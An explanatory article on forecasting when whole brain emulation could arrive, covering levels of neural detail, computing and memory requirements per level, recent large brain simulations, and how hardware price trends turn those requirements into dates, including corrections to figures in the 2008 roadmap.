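# From uncertainty about neural detail to probability distributions over whole brain emulation dates

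## What an emulation date forecast has to assume

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a computer model of the brain's parts and their interactions, and run that model on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. If it worked, people could copy human minds and skills like any other program. Societies might need decades to prepare for that, which is the usual reason for wanting a date. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for the technology after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and later forecasts use much of its vocabulary.

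The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine runs another machine's programs by reproducing that machine's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the word to brains in the same sense. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates it if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if its update rule F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

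Taken literally, this is too strict for brains. They very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which any small error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original diverge. But a brain also works despite a good deal of internal noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than that noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

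*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

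A dispute in March 2026 was about the same point. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fruit fly neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain and connected to a simulated body that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Viral posts called this an uploaded fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the body's software already contained the walking and grooming routines, so the brain model mostly switched them on and off, and a random signal could also have produced fly-like behavior. On this view, an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the living animal's. Eon Systems had itself listed most of the weaknesses, including the pre-trained controllers for the body.

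### Scale separation

Every emulation forecast assumes that a model can leave out most of the brain's physical detail. Scale separation would make this possible. When processes differ enough in size, energy or speed, usually by orders of magnitude, the large-scale behaviour can become independent of the small-scale details, so a model can replace those details with a summary. NECSI, a complex-systems institute, gives the example of the Earth, which an astronomer can treat as a single point when calculating its orbit.

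Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser as an example of a system with a gap between its small and large scales. Inside it a great many atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet an accurate simulation of how the laser's modes (its patterns of light) grow and decay needs only large-scale quantities. Their counterexample is turbulence in a fluid, which has no such gap, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without also simulating the small-scale flow.

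Scientists don't yet know whether the brain is more like the laser. Experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so very small disturbances do sometimes change behaviour. This is a reason to be careful about averaging, but it doesn't show that a model must include the chemistry inside those neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom name several places where a gap might lie. A model might replace the chemistry of a synapse (a connection between neurons) with a simple rule for how its strength changes. At a lower level, it might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could treat whole minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex, as units without modelling the neurons in them.

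*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) applies the scale separation assumption to forecasting. If the scales separate at some level, a coarser model lacks functions that matter, and a finer one takes more resources without being more faithful. There is then one required level, and a forecaster who doesn't know which it is can spread probability over the candidates.

If no such level exists, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible. Several of their other assumptions are also all-or-nothing, so a forecaster who drops one can't give any date, even a later one. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable aspects must make no difference to behaviour. Scientists must understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the result. Emulating the brain and some parts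 of the body must also be enough.

A forecast does not have to assume that anyone will understand how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. The behaviour of the whole brain should then follow, even if no one can explain it.

### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap's list of candidate levels goes back to John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants. Each model from level 5 to level 10 includes everything in the previous level and adds something.

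| Level | Name in the roadmap | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the wiring between them, common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Neurons that fire, and synapses whose state changes |
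| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the location of complexes and the cell's internal geometry |
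| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Computing demands rise steeply towards the bottom of the table, while the understanding a modeller needs increases towards the top. Basic mechanics is well understood, but what a whole brain area computes mostly isn't. A forecaster who bets on level 2 therefore assumes less progress in hardware but more in scientific understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulation may run at a finer level than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

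Level 4, the spiking level, treats a neuron as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The model keeps the wiring, the timing of each firing and a few numbers per synapse, such as its current strength. It leaves out the neuron's shape and whatever its branches do by themselves. The Eon fly is a model of this kind, and Eon Systems lists what it lacks: nonlinear effects in the dendrites (the branches that receive signals), the diversity of ion channels, hormones, learning, and most of the internal states, such as hunger or arousal, that make a real fly respond differently to the same smell. A spiking model need not lack all of these. Modellers have long run spiking networks that learn through synapses that strengthen or weaken with use.

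It is hard to say how much this simplification loses. Encouragingly, Sandberg and Bostrom report that a two-variable neuron model, published by Eugene Izhikevich in 2003, reproduces at least as many known firing features as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic biophysical description of a firing neuron, with about a hundredth of the arithmetic. But that comparison covers only the current at the cell body. Work on dendrites suggests that parts of a single neuron can act as small networks, which a model that treats the neuron as a single point cannot represent.

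The compartmental level, level 5, restores the neuron's shape. Modellers divide each neuron into segments, commonly short enough that voltages in neighbouring segments differ by only about 5 percent. They treat each segment as a small electrical circuit in which the membrane is a capacitor and the ion channels are variable resistors. This lets signals in the model interact along a branch before they reach the cell body. The model does not simulate most of the cell's chemistry and includes only its effect on the channels and synapses.

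Levels 6 to 10, the molecular levels, add that chemistry. Models at levels 6 and 7 track how much of each substance a segment contains, but not where each molecule is. That omission can matter in a synapse, where some substances are present in such small numbers that chance affects the outcome. Only level 10 follows single molecules. Molecular detail may be needed because about 200 chemical species take part in changing the strength of synapses, and because hormones and neuromodulators can shift the firing pattern of a whole network. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite work suggesting that much of this machinery may be redundant, with many parallel reactions carrying out a few core functions. If so, a handful of variables per synapse could represent most of it.

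The level of detail in a scan can also differ from that in the running model. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) argue that a wiring diagram alone is too poor a guide to function, since synapses that look alike can behave differently. They want to image the molecules as well, and to train a system that converts the images into the electrical parameters of a simulation. These parameters would sum up the net effect of everything the simulation leaves out, and experimenters would judge them by how well they predict a circuit's response to, say, a drug. Because this approach relies on scale separation, it would need molecular detail in the scan but only a compartmental model in the simulation. For now it is a proposal, because the datasets that pair such images with measurements of the same tissue don't exist.

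### What the emulation has to do

The required level also depends on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom order several criteria from less to more demanding. A functional brain emulation produces a substantial range of the activity typical of a brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, without being any particular person. An individual emulation resembles the original brain more than any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills. The higher criteria are fitness for a social role, consciousness and personal identity, which they list but mostly don't discuss.

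Emulating a particular person requires a minimum level of detail. A level 2 model uses wiring common to the species, and a level 3 model averages over time and often over groups of neurons, so neither can represent a person's own memories. Fiala thought capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and others at the workshop said level 5.

Learning requires finer detail, and how much finer depends on how long the emulation has to go on learning. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation whose synapses never change to be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new long-term memories. Adaptation over seconds seems to need only a few extra variables per synapse. Lasting memory is harder to model because long-term changes in neurons involve changes in gene expression, and nobody knows whether a simple rule can replace the gene network behind them. If it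 can't, the model needs at least part of level 7. Gene expression is slow, which would limit the extra computation, since a computer could update it far less often than it updates voltages. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by their learning horizon, from seconds through days to years. An emulation that only has to hold a conversation for an hour might work with much simpler synapses than one meant to live for decades.

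The definition of an emulation can settle part of the question in advance. Zanichelli and colleagues' "minimal brain emulation" includes neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators. A spiking model wouldn't meet that definition however well it behaved, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom leave open the possibility that such a model, their level 4, would be enough. A forecaster who adopts the stricter definition has ruled out the least computationally demanding serious candidate before assigning any probabilities.

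### Hardware dates, arrival dates and distributions

Forecasters measure the computing power each level needs in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain rise from 10^15 FLOP/s at level 3 to 10^30 at level 9 and 10^43 at level 10, a range of 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

For a given level of neural detail and a given trend in the price of computing, Sandberg and Bostrom find the earliest year in which a fixed budget, usually $1 million, buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. This is the hardware date. It depends on the budget and on the emulation's speed, since running at a tenth of the brain's speed takes only a tenth of the computing power.

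The arrival date is the first year in which an emulation exists, and more has to be in place by then. Sandberg's 2014 model has four conditions: enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a scanner that can capture at least one human brain at the required resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The budget enters through the hardware date, so the arrival date is the latest of three:

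T(arrival) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

For the same budget and speed, the hardware date is therefore a lower bound on the emulation date.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulated 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Brain imaging supplied the broad pattern of connections between regions. The individual synapses were random, and they never changed, because there was too little biological evidence to set rules for plasticity across a whole brain. To save memory, the program regenerated each synapse from a random-number seed when a neuron fired, instead of storing it. A real person's synapses can't be regenerated this way, so emulating that person's brain would require scanning and storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom had raised the same objection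 to a 2005 simulation by Izhikevich, which had 10^11 neurons and took 50 days to simulate one second. Computers have improved greatly since then, but the scan and much of the neuroscience are still missing.

Because so much is unknown, a forecast is better stated as a probability distribution over dates than as a single year. Percentiles are the easiest way to describe the distribution. The 25th percentile is the year by which the chance of success reaches 25 percent, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which it reaches 50 percent. In Sandberg's main model, the 25th percentile of the arrival date was 2053, the median was 2064 and the 75th percentile was 2080. He calculated these dates only from the scenarios in which an emulation eventually arrives. If there is some chance that one never arrives, the probability of seeing one by 2064 is below 50 percent, even if everything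 else in the model is right.

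## How much computing each level of detail needs

A hardware date depends first on how many FLOP/s an emulation takes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate this by multiplying three numbers:

FLOP/s = entities × operations per entity per time step × time steps per second

A simulation keeps track of entities such as connections, compartments or molecules, and updates every one of them at each small step of simulated time. Finer models need more computing because they contain more entities and include faster processes, which require shorter steps.

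| Level | Entities | Operations per entity | Steps per second | Roadmap's total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Compartmental | 10^15 compartments, each with 10 state variables | 10^3 per millisecond per compartment | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 10^2 metabolites | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
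| 7. Proteome | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins and metabolites | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins × 10 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins and metabolites × 10^2 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

In most rows, the computing requirement is exactly the number of entities times the operations per entity per step times the number of steps. At the metabolome level, 10^18 concentrations times 10^3 operations times 10^4 steps is 10^25. The requirement increases most from level 9 to level 10, mainly because the time steps are a billion times shorter. Level 10 also has 10,000 times more entities.

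The printed total for the spiking row, 10^18 FLOP/s, doesn't match the row's other figures. Ten operations on each of 10^15 connections, a thousand times a second, come to 10^19 FLOP/s. Counting neurons instead of connections gives only 10^15 FLOP/s. The printed total corresponds to one operation per connection per step.

The row's figure of 10^15 connections is also at the top of the plausible range, and this second problem nearly cancels the first. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain, and the most precise count they cite, for the neocortex alone, is 164 trillion. Using 170 trillion synapses and ten operations each gives 1.7 × 10^18. So 10^18 is a reasonable figure for a simple spiking model, though the row's own numbers don't produce it.

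The compartmental row has inconsistent units. The table lists 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, so 10^15 compartments need 10^21 FLOP/s, but the printed figure is 10^22. That figure would follow if each compartment takes 1,000 operations per time step and there are ten steps in a millisecond.

Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" but think exact numbers are unnecessary, since a tenfold error moves a hardware date by only about five years. They leave out the simulated body and its surroundings, which they expect to need a few hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the spiking total. A more serious omission may be the computing needed before the emulation runs, to process the scan and then fit the model's parameters to experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues say this fitting can take a lot of computing, but they found no reliable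 way to estimate how much.

### Five compartments or ten thousand

The roadmap allots 10^15 compartments to 10^11 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. Nobody knows whether a working emulation needs that many. Zanichelli and colleagues note that for many purposes two to five compartments per neuron may be enough to capture how its dendrites interact with its cell body. They also report a view that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

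Their 2025 report therefore uses two reference scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, spiking units whose voltage leaks back towards rest between inputs. Simulating each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. Each synapse has a fixed strength and passes on a current that rises and then fades after every spike. The more complex scenario gives each neuron five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Its synapses also become temporarily stronger or weaker with recent use.

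A total for the five-compartment scenario appears in a memo on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder (2026), *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The author wrote it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. They are rough estimates and need checking, but this one multiplies correctly. It takes the cost of each part from data that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their report:

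- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98 percent of the total of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. Updating a synapse takes only about eight operations, but each neuron has roughly 2,000 synapses, and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second. Per-neuron estimates can easily miss this. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple neuron needs one to ten million operations per second. That is about right for the neuron's own equations, but a five-compartment neuron needs about 160 million when its share of the synapses is included.

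The roadmap's compartmental total of 10^22 is about 700 times larger than 1.4 × 10^19, although both describe neurons divided into electrical compartments. The memo's figures imply a cost of about 690 operations per compartment per millisecond. If that cost and the cost of the synapses stay fixed, it is easy to see what happens as the neurons gain compartments:

| Compartments per neuron | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Neurons and synapses (FLOP/s) |
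|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^20 |

Going from five compartments per neuron to a hundred raises the total by less than half, because the synapses need more computing than the compartments until a neuron has about 230 of them. Even with 10,000 compartments per neuron, the roadmap's estimate is still about 17 times higher. Most of that gap is the factor of ten from the unclear units, and the rest comes from slightly different assumptions about how much computing a compartment needs and how many neurons there are.

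The computing needed for a "compartmental" emulation spans about three orders of magnitude. The low end is about what the spiking row gives when its entries are multiplied as written. A forecaster who decides that an emulation needs compartments still has to choose a number within that range or, preferably, spread probability over it.

### Computing a synapse only when a spike arrives

The total of 1.4 × 10^19 is for a clock-driven simulation, in which the program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second on average, so at 10,000 steps a second more than 99.9 percent of these updates are unnecessary. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. In the synapse model used here, each variable decays exponentially toward its resting value between spikes, so the program can calculate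 the current value directly with a formula.

One such jump takes about 100 operations, compared with eight for an ordinary step, but the program makes far fewer jumps. At one spike per second, simulating a synapse takes 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. At three spikes per second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

At one spike per second, event-driven computing reduces the computation needed for synapses by a factor of about 800, from 1.4 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s because the voltages inside them keep changing between spikes. The total therefore falls by a factor of only about 44, and further savings on the synapses would hardly reduce it.

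Real machines achieve only part of this gain. A spike's target synapses are scattered across memory, which graphics processors (GPUs) access inefficiently, and in a large machine many spikes must travel between chips. djbinder allows for a speedup of 10 to 50 times but considers the lower end easier to defend, because the published benchmarks cover only networks that fit on one GPU. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the benefit shrinks in dense networks with high firing rates, and that most simulation software still lacks the necessary functions.

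The memo's reduced estimate is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. To reach it, the author first doubles the original total to about 3 × 10^19 to allow for long-term learning, then divides by the event-driven speedup. Finally, the author halves the result because the simulation could use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

The final halving is doubtful because shorter numbers let a chip do about twice as many operations per second but don't reduce the number of operations the simulation needs. The memo also uses the faster 16-bit speed when it converts operations into chips, so it counts the gain twice. Without the halving, the range is about 6 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18. That is still at most a tenth of the doubled total, and close to the roadmap's figure for the much simpler spiking level.

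Spiking models would benefit even more, since their neurons need little arithmetic. At 40 operations per millisecond each, 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons use 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If each synapse uses 100 operations per spike, as above, and neurons fire once a second, the total is about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s before hardware losses, or about one-fiftieth of the roadmap's total for spiking models. Sandberg and Bostrom chose to assume that algorithms would not improve, which they considered conservative.

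### Why memory sets the size of the machine

An event-driven program can skip computation for an idle synapse, but it must still store where the synapse connects, how strong it is and some of its recent history. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, put the usual minimum at 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes at the spiking level, or 8,000 terabytes for their 10^15 connections. The memo allows 16 bytes, or 32 if the synapse can also learn over the long term. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need about 5,400 terabytes, which the author expects 16-bit numbers to reduce to about 3,500.

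An H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3,500 terabytes takes about 40,000 of them. The arithmetic needs only 5,000 by the memo's count, or about 9,000 without the double counting. The memory requirement therefore determines the size of the machine, and the double counting doesn't affect it.

By the memo's estimate, running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent. Only the 40,000 figure includes all the synapses, and it is the better supported on present evidence. The lower figures depend on deleting many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown to be possible in a biologically detailed brain simulation.

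A clock-driven simulation also needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes per second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second, so this would take about nine million chips, or 900,000 if reusing data cut the traffic tenfold. The arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 chips.

A slower emulation needs fewer FLOP/s but just as much memory, so running at a tenth of the brain's speed does not cut the hardware cost tenfold unless the synapses can be stored in slower, cheaper memory. Memory has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

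In the roadmap, storage rises only from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes between the spiking and compartmental levels, while processing rises 10,000-fold. Both requirements become enormous at the molecular levels. Storage reaches a million terabytes at the metabolome level, a billion at level 9, and about 3 × 10^14 at level 10.

### What the recent estimates leave out

Both 2025 scenarios omit long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses, so the emulations could not form new memories. They also omit neuromodulation and the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues state that neither scenario is an upper bound.

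The memo's figure of 1.4 × 10^19 has the same gaps. The memo's reduced range does include long-term plasticity, by doubling both the arithmetic and the bytes per synapse, but it omits neuromodulation and glia.

Doubling the arithmetic may be enough if simple learning rules work. Many of the processes involved are slow, so a program could update them once a second or less often. One standard rule changes a synapse according to whether the sending or the receiving neuron fired first. If each neuron fired once per second, applying this rule across the whole brain would add only about 10^16 FLOP/s. Calcium is the main exception because it rises within about a millisecond of a spike. Following it closely at every synapse could multiply the arithmetic by five instead of two.

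The memo's author doubts that simple rules work, because they have no inputs for the molecular processes through which sleep, stress and many drugs affect learning. If no compact rule can stand in for those processes, the allowance is far too small and the computing requirement rises towards those in the molecular rows of the roadmap's table.

The memo's example for those rows is a 2025 simulation of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. Bartol and colleagues tracked about 1,000 molecules. Ten seconds of biological time took roughly ten days on one supercomputer node, more than 86,000 times slower than real time, and the brain has trillions of synapses. Simulations that follow individual atoms are slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these usually cover nanoseconds or less and reach a few microseconds at best,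 and therefore expect such work to supply parameters for simpler models.

### The Fudan simulation

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, as many as in a human brain, connected by 47.8 trillion synapses (*Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, 2024). The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs and was between 65 and about 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of biological time, which would take around ten hours at the slowest speed.

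This was an easier task than any of the emulations estimated above. Each neuron had fewer than 600 synapses on average, compared with about 2,000 in the recent estimates. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which came to less than 5 bytes per synapse across the whole machine. The memo allows 32 bytes for a synapse with long-term plasticity. The researchers also estimated the model's connections from brain scans that divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, rather than copying anyone's actual wiring.

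They then tuned the model until its activity resembled a person's fMRI recordings, which track blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The correlation across the cortex was 0.75, which is a fairly good match, but fMRI averages over huge numbers of neurons, so it can't show whether the model's individual neurons behaved correctly.

The slow speed fits the argument about memory. Schons estimates that even the simplest model of a human brain needs about 20,000 GPUs, and expects those GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

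A count of operations can underestimate the computing a simulation needs. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues modelled the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K computer. Zanichelli and colleagues give the machine's capacity as 11.3 petaflops, or 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the speed as 578 times slower than real time. If speed rose in proportion to the machine's capacity, running in real time would have taken about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is roughly a hundred times the 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s calculated from the roadmap's rule of ten operations per connection per millisecond. The comparison is crude, because the model's neurons were more complicated than the rule assumes and better software might have run faster.

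## How orders of magnitude become years

The computing requirements for different levels of detail differ by factors of thousands or millions, but the hardware dates differ only by decades, because computing gets cheaper exponentially. Suppose a budget buys C₀ FLOP/s in a starting year t₀, and ten times more every r years after that. In year t it buys

C(t) = C₀ × 10^((t − t₀)/r)

The hardware date is the year in which this amount reaches the requirement, R. Taking logarithms gives

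T(hardware) = t₀ + r × (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀)

The difference in brackets is the number of orders of magnitude by which the budget falls short in the starting year, and r is the number of years it takes to gain one order of magnitude. If a budget buys 10^15 FLOP/s today, an emulation needs 10^18, and computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the wait is 3 × 5 = 15 years.

If each order of magnitude takes r years, a forecaster who knows the requirement only to within k orders of magnitude gets dates spread over k × r years. Changing the budget or the starting year moves every date by the same amount, so the spread stays the same. An error in r changes the spread and matters most for the most detailed models. One extra year per order of magnitude delays a model that is three orders away by three years, and a model that is ten orders away by ten.

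Hardware studies usually give growth in units other than years per order of magnitude (r). If speed per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, then r = 1/log₁₀(1 + g), so at 30 percent annual growth, r is about 8.8 years. If speed per dollar doubles every d years, r is about 3.3 × d.

### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom give two dates for each level, one based on ordinary commodity computers and one on supercomputers. For commodity computers, they found that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had risen a little more slowly than instruction speed, so their formula divides 5.6 by 0.88, which gives about 6.4 years per order of magnitude.

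The formula starts in 2007, when $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar. Emulation at the spiking level requires 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 5.63 orders of magnitude more. At 6.36 years per order of magnitude, the rate before rounding, that increase takes 35.8 years and gives a date late in 2042, which matches the roadmap. The same calculation reproduces every other date in the commodity column.

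The formula for the supercomputer column starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that delivered about 10^15 FLOP/s for roughly $100 million, and assumes 3.7 years per order of magnitude. At Roadrunner's price, $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. The spiking level requires five orders of magnitude more, which would take 5 × 3.7 years from 2008 and give a date of 2026, but the roadmap lists 2019.

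| Level | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Commodity date, $1 million | Supercomputer date as printed | Supercomputer formula for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Compartmental | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The printed supercomputer dates are correct only for a budget of $100 million, the price of Roadrunner, but the column heading says $1 million. That difference of two orders of magnitude shifts the dates by about seven years. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the heading's error, giving 2019, 2033 and 2044 as the dates for $1 million.

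Another problem with the rate of 3.7 years is that it comes from data without prices. Sandberg and Bostrom measured it from the total speed of the machines on the Top500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. They suggest that these machines improved faster than single-processor systems partly because each new one had more processors. Extra processors cost money, so part of that growth would not help a project with a fixed budget.

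In both columns, uncertainty about biology becomes years of uncertainty about the date. The spiking and metabolome levels are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to 45 years at the commodity rate and about 26 at the supercomputer rate. The printed supercomputer dates are 25 years apart because the roadmap drops fractions of a year. The population level and level 9 are 15 orders of magnitude apart, and their commodity dates are 2023 and 2119.

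The rate at which computing per dollar improves was also uncertain in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom's fit to the whole price record gave a statistical range of 5.3 to 5.9 years for a tenfold gain in instructions per dollar, but their fits to separate 20-year stretches ranged from about 3.5 to 8.7 years. The wider range converts to 4.0 to 9.9 years for a tenfold gain in floating-point speed per dollar. At those rates, $1 million would first buy enough computing for emulation at the spiking level between 2029 and 2062, and at the metabolome level between 2057 and 2131.

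### Budget and running speed

Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion, the roadmap's "Manhattan project" level, reduces the shortfall by three orders of magnitude. This brings a date forward by 19 years at the commodity rate or 11 at the supercomputer rate. The commodity dates become 2023, 2049 and 2068. The roadmap also gives 11.1 years as the amount to subtract from its supercomputer dates, but those dates already assume a budget of $100 million, so raising it to $1 billion brings them forward by only 3.7 years.

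Because the effect is logarithmic, each further year costs more than the last. Adding $999 million to a $1 million budget gains 19 years at the commodity rate, while adding another $9 billion gains only six more.

Running the emulation at a thousandth of the brain's speed also makes the date 19 or 11 years earlier, provided the project can still pay for the memory. One day of emulated life would then take nearly three years. That speed might be tolerable for checking whether a model's neurons behave correctly over a few seconds, but not for talking to it. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would arrive 19 or 11 years later than a real-time one.

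Emulating a smaller brain also takes less computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the requirement scales with the number of synapses. A macaque has about 14 percent as many synapses as a human, and a mouse about 0.1 percent. At the commodity rate, a macaque emulation would come 5.4 years before a human one at the same level of detail, and a mouse emulation 19 years before the human one.

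### Restarting the calculation in 2026

A new calculation needs the speed and price of a current chip. NVIDIA lists several speeds for Rubin, its newest data-centre GPU. Rubin's general-purpose cores perform 130 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Its tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, reach 4,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Tensor cores suit AI models, whose work is mostly matrix multiplication. A brain simulation spends most of its arithmetic updating the separate equations of neurons and synapses, so the lower figure is safer to use. If programmers could do all of that work on tensor cores, they would gain about 1.5 orders of magnitude in speed.

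The research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a Rubin GPU sells for about $55,000, according to Bu Shuqing (2026), in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. At that price, $1 million buys 18 GPUs, or 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This starting point is generous because it leaves out the other hardware that GPUs need. Bernstein estimates that a complete rack of 72 GPUs, with its processors, memory, storage and networking, costs $9.1 million, so $1 million buys only about 10^15 FLOP/s once that hardware is included. Starting from the rack price would delay every date below by one and a half to three years.

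The choice of rate matters more. Three candidates are:

- 4.2 years per order of magnitude. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak hardware speed has grown threefold every two years.
- 6.4 years, the roadmap's commodity rate.
- 8.5 years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31.3 percent a year between 2007 and 2025.

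| Model | Requirement (FLOP/s) | 4.2 years per order | 6.4 years per order | 8.5 years per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 10^18 | 2037 | 2043 | 2048 |
| Compartmental, five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2042 | 2050 | 2058 |
| Compartmental, roadmap's figure | 10^22 | 2054 | 2068 | 2082 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2066 | 2088 | 2108 |

These dates, rounded to the nearest year, are when $1 million would buy enough hardware to run an emulation in real time. From the spiking to the metabolome level, they span 29, 45 or 60 years, depending on the assumed rate of hardware improvement. The two compartmental rows are 12 to 24 years apart, so much of the uncertainty would remain even if people agreed that an emulation needs compartments.

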